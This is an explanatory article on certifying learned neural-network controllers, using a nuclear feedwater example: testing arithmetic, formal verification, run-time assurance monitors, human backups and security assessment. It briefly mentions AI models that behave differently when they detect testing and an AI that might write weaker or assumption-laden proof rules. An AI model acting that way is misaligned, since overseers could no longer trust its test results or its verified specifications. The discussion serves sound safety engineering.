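A protection system acts only on demand. If it fails on each demand with probability p, it handles n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the same reasoning gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Feedwater controller: under one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure: under one in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
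| Protection system: under one failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| Protection system: under one failure in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands |

If a simulated demand takes ten minutes, 2,995 of them take three weeks, so a claim like the one in Sizewell B's final safety case is practical to test. The controller is harder to test because it needs 300,000 hours without a failure, and a single failure would raise the total to about 474,000 hours.

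Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but not enough for aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

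They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its developers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

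The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. For very reliable software, testing cannot establish how often versions fail together. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably miss it.

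Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who knows nothing else about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Even if a developer's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, similar reasoning leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next will not be reliable enough.

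Computers have since become much faster. A plant simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors would complete three billion hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt is then about the simulator and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result was right. If the simulator models the bubbles in the steam generator incorrectly, that error will be present for all three billion hours.

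### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from the assessor, then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those consistent with these beliefs.

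Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. Their assessor starts with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε, and wants confidence C that it is below a less demanding limit, p. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise only just above p. If the test produces no failures, its required length is approximately

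n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

By the ordinary formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

The same equation applies to the feedwater network. Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and the goal is 100 times better. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the network meets the goal would need under nine years of testing instead of 34, while one who starts out 10% confident would need 59. If the limit were one dangerous failure in a billion hours, even the more confident assessor would need 86,000 years.

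Bloomfield and Rushby can predict further ahead because they start from 95% confidence that conventional assurance has left no faults. On that basis, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. A manufacturer could test for 10,000 hours, justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and use that experience to justify a longer period. They call this bootstrapping. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the approach ethical as long as the initial risk is already tolerable.

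For a neural network, it is hard to say where the 95% confidence would come from. In conventional software it comes from understanding the design, but engineers lack that understanding of a learned controller. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple, conventionally verified safety equipment around the network could supply the initial confidence instead.

Caution about the prior also increases the amount of testing needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor commits to only a few of the probabilities that this prior implies, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

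Retraining a network also makes the earlier evidence less useful. Suppose one version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a new version needs another 19 million miles if its maker is 99% sure that it is at least as safe as the first. If the maker is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than the first version did, because the strong initial belief was about the first version.

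### What the arithmetic assumes

All these formulas require tests that represent real use. A power station spends most of its time at steady power, with occasional startups and very rare pump failures. Engineers can test pump failures more often than they occur, but then they have to weight the results by the expected frequency of those failures, which is uncertain.

The formulas also treat test results as independent. The feedwater network reads its sensors 86,400 times a day, but on a quiet day it sees almost the same situation every time, so those readings are closer to one test than to 86,400. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can even reduce the confidence a cautious assessor should have. If successes tend to come in streaks, a long streak might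 be weak evidence of how often the system fails.

The system and its surroundings must also stay the same, and a plant ages even if the network's weights are frozen.

Failure records should include the type of failure. A car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, but some logs record only that it was wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative. A feedwater log should likewise record whether the controller supplied too much water or too little.

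Some advanced AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Even a perfect test record sets no upper bound on such a model's failure rate in service, because the tests do not sample how it behaves there.

### Guarantees from data

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. One of the simplest covers a model that training selects from N possibilities, using n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ, its true error rate exceeds its error rate in training by no more than

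√[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose developers trained the feedwater network to imitate the old controller, and counted an error whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. If each of the network's 4,609 weights takes up 32 bits, the number of possible networks, N, is 2^147,488, and ln N is about 102,000. A year of readings, one per second, provides 31.5 million examples. Even if the examples were independent, the bound would guarantee only an error rate within four percentage points of the rate in training, which allows about 3,500 extra errors a day. Reducing the margin to one in 100,000 would take 16 million years of readings.

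The bound is weak because it has to hold for every network that training might have produced. Testing the finished network on fresh data avoids this problem. If the network made no errors on 31.5 million new, independent examples, we could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about one in ten million. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but these generally still assume that future data will resemble past data.

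EASA looked for practical methods through a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), carried out by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA (2024), the project studied how to show that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust. Its researchers assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a development process that puts EASA's guidance into practice. The process helps developers organise their evidence, but it does not guarantee a failure rate.

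Some certifiers already rely on statistical tests. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV Austria audits AI. TÜV Austria's scheme calls for a statistical definition of where the system will work, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples. Its auditors have found test data leaked into training, poorly defined domains and missing checks for drift, any of which can make a good score misleading.

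*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for high-risk AI. An authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera. The developer would take images that the network classifies correctly, disturb each one at random many times, and record the highest score the network gives any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after rescaling, the developer can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Hoeffding's inequality then converts the average failure rate across the images into an upper limit for the category of image tested.

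The method needs no access to the weights. Levy and Perl report testing it on small collision-avoidance networks, for which another program could calculate the exact probabilities. The estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

An accuracy of 1% falls far short of the one-in-a-billion target in the main example, an automatic braking system. In a normal distribution, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the average, where a modest sample contains no data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality isn't a practical alternative, because limiting the error in an average to one in a billion with 99% confidence takes more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, or over 60,000 years at a million images a second.

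The example also sets its target per hour, whereas the method measures failures per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the target for each image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ if every wrong image counted as a failure. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept, with no measured failure rate, and acknowledge that random sampling could miss a small but catastrophic region. The proposal's first step is more useful, as it requires an authority to state publicly what failure rate it will accept. The statistics are much more manageable for targets such as one in 1,000.

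### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The three-unit network that cuts the feedwater when the water is 30 centimetres low is small enough to verify by hand. Its output, u, should stay within three points of x, the water's shortfall in centimetres.

Once a solver fixes which ReLU units are active and which give zero, the output is a linear function of the input, which is easy to check. Three units have eight combinations of states, but apart from the boundaries only three can occur:

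| Range of x | Active units | Output u | Gap between u and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 to 0 | h₂ | x | 0 |
| 0 to 20 | h₁ | x | 0 |
| 20 to 30 | h₁ and h₃ | 100 − 4x | 5(x − 20) |

The gap exceeds three points once x passes 20.6. A solver would report a counterexample, such as x = 30, and could prove that the network is correct for every value from −30 to 20.6, including those nobody tested.

Larger networks have too many combinations of unit states to check one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the Reluplex solver and applied it to ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Researchers had compressed the ACAS Xu tables into 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 hidden ReLU units and five outputs: no action needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In principle, the 300 units in each network have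 about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

Reluplex avoids most of them by first solving the linear parts of the problem and splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. Many later solvers calculate the range of values that can reach each unit. In the three-unit network, for example, h₃ stays inactive while x is below 20, so a proof for that range doesn't need to split it.

Among other properties, Katz and colleagues proved that a network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The proof covered a specified range of distances, angles and speeds. Some proofs took more than a day, and five attempts ran out of time. They also checked whether, when the aircraft were far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network would always either repeat that advice or advise no action. Using Reluplex, they found an input for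 which it did neither.

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. ReLU units can compute logical operations. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore encode any puzzle that asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A method that verified every network quickly would also solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and many real networks are easier to verify.

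Formal verification of neural networks has progressed quickly. Researchers have held an annual competition for verification tools since 2020, and the leading tools now settle nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether it can be verified. Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand neurons, but the competition has included image classifiers with many millions of weights. The questions about those classifiers concern small changes to particular images. Proving something about all the images a camera might record is much harder, partly because nobody can define that set mathematically.

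The tools can also be wrong. In the competition, some have reported a property as proved when another tool had found a counterexample. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can undermine even a correct argument. They found inputs that caused errors in networks a verifier had reported as robust, because the verifier and the running network rounded numbers differently. A certificate would therefore need a proof about the network as it runs on the plant's own computer.

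The feedwater network, with five inputs and 128 hidden units, is smaller than an ACAS Xu network. Engineers could reasonably expect to prove limits on its output for given readings, for example that it never fully closes the valve while steam flow is high.

### From the network to the plant

The operator cares more about the water level than about the network's output, and the level depends on how the plant responds. Similarly, a proof that a network advises a right turn in certain situations does not show that two aircraft will miss each other after a series of turns.

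In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that followed advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found situations in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. The networks were for an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about the system in service. But it shows that years of proofs about individual outputs had not settled the main safety question, which is whether the networks prevent collisions.

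Suppose engineers want to prove that the feedwater network returns the water to its normal level within five minutes. The network acts once a second, so the proof has to follow 300 decisions, each of which affects the next reading. A direct approach would chain together 300 copies of the network, with 38,400 hidden units in total, and put a model of the steam generator between each copy and the next. Solvers usually simplify such problems by calculating a range that is certain to contain the true water level. The range tends to widen at every step and may eventually include dangerous levels that the plant would never reach.

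An invariant can avoid the need for a long chain of proofs covering each second in turn. It is a set of plant states that the system cannot leave once inside. If every state in the set is safe, it is enough to prove that a plant starting anywhere in the set will still be in it one second later, because the same proof then applies to every later second. Checking a proposed invariant is often much easier than finding one, but the result is still only as good as the model of the plant.

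### Proofs that AI writes

In 2026, AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so engineers can use an untrusted AI to write one. Researchers in Australia who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on roughly 8,700 lines of code. AI could greatly reduce the cost of verifying the software around a learned controller by doing much of that work. It could also search for invariants that link the neural network to the plant it controls.

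Verifying neural networks is still NP-complete, and AI cannot prove a property that a network lacks. Someone also has to choose which property to prove. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby think that identifying the assumptions about a system's surroundings is often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering it. The software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX met its requirements, so a proof would only have confirmed that it met them.

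A sensible-looking rule for the feedwater network could cause similar trouble, even with a valid proof that the network follows it. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that the network always increases the flow when the measured level is more than 20 centimetres low. When the turbine suddenly draws less steam, the bubbles in the steam generator shrink and the measured level falls, although the vessel is not short of water. A network that satisfies the rule would then add water, and the level could end up too high when the bubbles recover.

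If AI writes the rule as well as the proof, people have to read the rule especially carefully. An AI could write a weaker rule that is easier to prove, or add an assumption that excludes the difficult cases. The rule is usually much shorter than the proof, so people can read it, but judging it takes someone who understands both steam generators and Lean.

A sound proof of the right property could also shorten testing by raising the initial confidence θ in the formula for conservative Bayesian inference. How much it should raise θ is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such data, a regulator has little basis for deciding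 whether a proof should raise θ to 50% or to 90%. The feedwater network would need 34 years of failure-free testing at 50%, but fewer than nine at 90%.

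## Can a certified safeguard make an uncertified controller acceptable?

Neither testing nor proof can yet show that the feedwater network will almost never fail. Engineers can instead assume that it will sometimes fail, and surround it with simpler equipment that they know how to certify. In one such design, called run-time assurance, a certified monitor watches the uncertified controller and switches control to a certified backup when the plant approaches a limit. Unlike the protection system, the backup is designed to keep the plant running. For the feedwater valve, it could be the conventional controller that the network replaced.

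### How the switch works

On the feedwater valve, the same steps would repeat every second:

1. The network proposes a flow.
2. The monitor predicts where that flow would take the plant by the next second.
3. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from there, the network's command goes to the valve.
4. If it could not, a switch disconnects the network and connects the backup.
5. The network gets control back once the plant is well inside its limits.

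*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), separates two sets of conditions that are easy to confuse. One contains every state in which nothing has yet gone wrong. The other, the recoverable region, contains only the states from which the backup can keep things that way. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer save it. With x′ as the predicted state and R as the recoverable region, *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as, in effect:

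command = the network's, if x′ is in R; otherwise the backup's

This rule does not depend on how the network works. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and that work remains valid if they retrain or replace the network.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the system it controlled. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controls used sophisticated new software, with simpler controls derived from the older 747 as a backup.

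ASTM International, a standards organisation, made the idea a standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed ones. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. It also requires an inner limit, at which the monitor must act, and an outer limit, beyond which the safeguard has failed. The safeguard can be relied on only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it.

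Under the standard, the danger posed by the uncertified function determines how much evidence the safeguard needs. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup would normally have to meet level A. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

### The latest moment to switch

A water tank shows how engineers find the edge of the recoverable region. Suppose the tank overflows at 300 centimetres. With the inlet valve fully open and the outlet blocked, the water rises 2 centimetres a second. The monitor takes up to two seconds to detect a high level and send a command. The backup then takes ten seconds to close the valve, and the inflow falls steadily to zero as it closes.

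The water rises 4 centimetres before the valve starts to move. It rises another 10 while the valve closes, because the average rate over those ten seconds is 1 centimetre a second. The highest level at which the monitor can safely switch is therefore

300 − 2 × (2 + 10/2) = 286 centimetres

When the level in the tank is 295 centimetres and the valve is wide open, the tank hasn't overflowed yet, but nobody can stop it from overflowing. If the level sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the monitor has to switch at 283 centimetres.

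A monitor that also measures the inflow can switch to the backup later. If the water is rising by only half a centimetre a second, the backup needs about 3.4 centimetres of margin, even if the network keeps opening the valve until the switch. This gives the network more room to work in, but it makes the monitor more complicated and dependent on a second sensor.

The steam generator is a harder case than the tank, because closing the valve makes the tank safe but a steam generator without feedwater boils dry. Its backup must therefore keep controlling the flow, and its recoverable region has a lower edge as well as an upper one. The measured level is also misleading when the steam flow changes suddenly. For plants like this, engineers often can't write the edge of the region as a formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor repeatedly simulates what the backup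 would do from the present state. The simulation must end in a state the system can stay in, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling at a safe height, and it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

### How much risk is left

Suppose that, even with a monitor and backup, the network drives the plant to the protection system's limit 0.1 times a year. If the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the accident rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or one accident in 100,000 years. This estimate depends on both numbers and on the assumption that the protection system fails independently of the network, monitor and backup.

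| Case | Demands a year | Accidents a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| The network reaches the limit every month | 12 | 0.0012 | About 830 years |
| One demand in 100 comes from a faulty sensor that also blinds the protection system | 0.1 | 0.00101 | About 990 years |

In the last case, making the protection system ten times more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the accidents would come from the shared sensor. The monthly case may be worse than it looks, because operators rely on periodic tests to find hidden faults in protection equipment. A test every six months is likely to find a fault before the next demand if demands come once in ten years, but not if they come every month.

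The operator also has to justify the figure of 0.1. For 95% confidence, the formula for failure-free testing would require 30 years of operation without a demand. After one such year, the operator could claim only that demands come fewer than three times a year, which gives an accident rate below one in about 3,300 years. That is a useful result from so little evidence about the network, and nearly all of it comes from the protection system. But it assumes that the protection system handles the network's mistakes as reliably as the pump and valve failures that engineers designed it for. A network that made the water level swing rapidly might create conditions they didn't design for.

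### Fighter jets and other evidence

The safeguard with the best record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used in American fighter aircraft. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

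*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's magazine, reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were representative of real dives, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 demands. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. By August 2020 it had saved ten pilots in nine aircraft, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One. Between 1992 and 2004, before the system was fitted, 34 F-16s flew into the ground, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk.

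These figures are strong evidence that the system saves lives, though they leave out crashes it failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries. They are evidence about the safeguard but not about learned controllers, because the uncertified controller here is the pilot. In its worked example of ground-collision avoidance, ASTM classes the pilot as the "unassured function".

Learned controllers have also flown aircraft with safeguards in place. Between December 2022 and September 2023, they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period, which would be very difficult under ordinary certification. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

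The Japanese company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. Even 840 hours without a failure would show only that the controller fails less than once in about 280 hours. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) reports that another learned controller worked perfectly on a chemical tank where a conventional one could not be used, but gives no figures. Bye argues that a nuclear plant could use a learned controller if designers confined it to a few inputs and outputs and a separate safety system dealt with the consequences of failure.

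The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues described in August 2026 go further. In them, networks replace tables of collision-avoidance advice, and the safeguard stores the right answer wherever a network is wrong. For the version that advises turns, the networks matched 99.65% of the original entries, leaving about 7,500 exceptions to store. For climbs and descents, they matched 97.77% of a much larger table, leaving about 800,000. Even with a very poor network, the system would give the listed advice every time, but it would need a bigger table of exceptions.

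The combined system rounds each real situation to the nearest listed one, but the original tables blend the values of several neighbours, so the two can still give different advice. The method also wouldn't suit the feedwater network, because that network has no table of right answers.

### Where the safeguard runs out

Some systems can't quickly reach a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to fly it, perhaps all the way to a runway. That makes the backup far more complicated than one that closes a valve. Garmin's Autoland does this for pilots who can no longer fly, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency. It worked, but one success is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

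A power grid is worse still, because supply has to match demand continuously and shutting the grid down is itself an accident. A monitor that protects one part of a grid may also harm the rest. During the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, a protective relay in Ohio responded to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit and disconnected a major line. Nearby lines then overloaded, and other relays disconnected them.

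A monitor also can't respond to what it can't sense. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a terrain map, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. It therefore can't respond to a new tower that is missing from the map. If a controller, its monitor and its backup all use satellite positioning, losing the signal disables all three.

Learned controllers add the problem of recognising unfamiliar conditions. Adelard says operators should not rely heavily on monitors that try to detect inputs unlike the training data, because those monitors depend on the same data. It also warns against treating a network's own confidence score as a probability.

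Needless switching also adds risk. A monitor that checks the plant every second makes 31.5 million checks a year. If one in a million is a false alarm, the backup takes over needlessly about 32 times a year. If one in a hundred of those handovers upsets the plant enough to reach the protection system's limit, the safeguard causes about 0.3 demands a year, three times as many as the network in the first calculation. In the tank, a monitor that switched at 283 centimetres and switched back at 282 could also flip rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. Returning control only below, say, 270 centimetres would prevent that.

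Because false alarms concerned them, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked its aims. The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. A system that acts when nothing is wrong can cause a crash, as MCAS did with two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft.

Finally, a controller can do harm without leaving the permitted region. The feedwater network could wear out its valve with constant small movements, or keep the water high enough to make the steam wet, without triggering the monitor. A network trained with the safeguard in place might also learn to rely on it. In simulations in 2022, some reinforcement-learning controllers did so. In a plant, that would raise the demand rate used in the risk sum.

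### Should the safety case rest on the surroundings?

Bloomfield and Rushby think assurance should rest mostly on the safeguard. Since nobody understands a trained network well enough to certify it conventionally, they would trust it as little as possible and put simpler systems around it. If one of those systems also needs AI, a still simpler one should guard it, and so on until the last guard is conventionally engineered. Engineers can then make a strong claim about the overall system while assuming very little about the network. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the "trustworthiness perspective", which tries to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions.

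They themselves raise the main objection, that a guard on a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are and only AI can detect them. They accept that such systems need both approaches. The objection matters much less for the feedwater valve, because conventional instruments already measure level, flow and pressure.

Adelard also favours justifying the whole system, but notes that the more tightly a guard limits the network, the easier the network is to monitor and the less reason there is to have it. If the recoverable region is small, the plant may run on the old controller much of the time.

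A further difficulty is that the risk depends on how often the network will call on the guard, as well as on the guard's failure probability. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. For the feedwater network, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach still looks better, because it is feasible to show that a network causes fewer than three demands a year but not that it almost never fails.

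### When the backup is a person

ASTM allows a human to be the backup. Adelard expects this to be common, because jobs that need AI usually have no conventional controller to fall back on. Whether a human backup works depends first on whether the person can take over in time. In a simulator study published by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in 2017, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car at 70 miles an hour. They faced no emergency and had no time limit.

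If a person needed 25 seconds instead of the monitor's two, the water in the tank would rise 50 centimetres before the valve began to close and another 10 afterwards, so the handover would have to start at 240 centimetres instead of 286. Nuclear designers are more cautious. German practice, for example, is to automate protective actions so that operators don't have to intervene in the first 30 minutes of an accident, during which the water in the tank would rise 36 metres.

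People who take over may also do the wrong thing. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly held up, but many had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Supervisors of automation need these skills most. In November 2026, an American safety committee for private and light aviation warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

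Handovers also tend to happen at bad moments, because whatever the automation can't handle often confuses the person too. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

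A better network could make it harder for operators to take over. If it needs help once in ten years, many operators will never have taken over from it outside a simulator. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after long periods of only watching, and whether a generation that has only ever watched could intervene. He half-seriously suggests giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. Regular periods of manual control would preserve the skill more safely, though the plant would lose some of the network's benefit.

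The feedwater operator could reasonably count on people to handle slow faults, such as a level that drifts over an hour, if the control room has an independent reading and crews practise taking over. Faster faults need an automatic backup.

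## Does a safety certificate still hold when someone attacks the system?

Automatic backups and practised crews protect a plant against random failures. Failure rates are a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who can search for the exact conditions in which a controller goes wrong.

Suppose the feedwater network wrongly closes the valve for one in a billion of the readings it receives in normal service. At one reading a second, that happens about once every 32 years. An attacker who has found one of those readings and can forge the sensor signals can cause the same error within a second.

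An attack can also defeat the assumption that redundant systems fail independently. Suppose each of a plant's four steam generators has its own copy of the network, and each copy fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing in the same hour would be 10⁻²⁰. But the copies are identical, so an attack that exploits a flaw in one can exploit it in all four, and at every other plant that bought the product. In February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe in one operation. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept running.

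The parts of a safety case that assume nothing about the network still hold if an intruder takes it over. If a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, an intruder who drives the plant to its limit has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. That figure assumes the intruder can't tamper with the protection system or its sensors. But in 2017, intruders planted malware, now known as Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down.

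### Who checks security, and how often

Nobody can give a probability for an attack, so security assessors usually ask how difficult one would be to carry out. Four schemes cover most of the equipment in this field.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326A / ED-202A (aircraft) | Attack paths, their effects on safety, and the protection against them | The manufacturer, with review by the aviation authority | At certification, then after relevant changes or new threats |
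| 10 CFR 73.54 (US reactors) | The plant's cybersecurity plan and a sample of its systems | The operator and NRC inspectors | NRC: every three years; operator: at least every two, or as its plan specifies |
| IEC 62443 (industrial control) | A developer's methods, a product or a whole control system | Usually a private certifier, if a customer or law requires it | Varies; the ISASecure scheme renews certificates for development methods every three years |
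| Common Criteria (IT products) | One version of a product, against stated security requirements | A licensed laboratory; a national body issues the certificate | Once per version; certificates normally last five years |

RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE publish the aviation process jointly, so it has two names. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts the process as one way to comply. For the stall guard, engineers would identify what needs protecting, trace how an attacker could reach it (for example, through the port for loading software), and work out how an attack would affect the aircraft. They would then weigh the severity of the effect against the difficulty of the attack, and add protection until the remaining risk was acceptable. Where necessary, testers also have to probe the system as an adversary would.

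In the United States, FAA engineers review the manufacturer's risk assessment, the aircraft's architecture and the test results, according to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by Congress's audit office. The FAA has mostly done this through special conditions, which it writes for individual designs. It proposed a general rule in August 2024, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) expected the final version in the second half of 2026. GAO found no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, but noted that growing connections between systems create more opportunities for one.

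EASA expects manufacturers to assess unforeseen threats after certification, but AMC 20-42 sets no interval for doing so. Regulators also disagree about what airlines must do. Minutes of a December 2025 standards meeting (RTCA, 2026) record that the FAA expects airlines to submit a completed checklist from a companion standard. EASA treats the same standard as a set of measures that airlines apply only if the manufacturer asks for them.

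The American nuclear rule, eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "high assurance" of protection against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. It covers safety, security and emergency systems, and any supporting equipment that would harm them if compromised. Each operator writes a cybersecurity plan for the NRC to approve. Nearly all operators have used an industry template with 147 security controls, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

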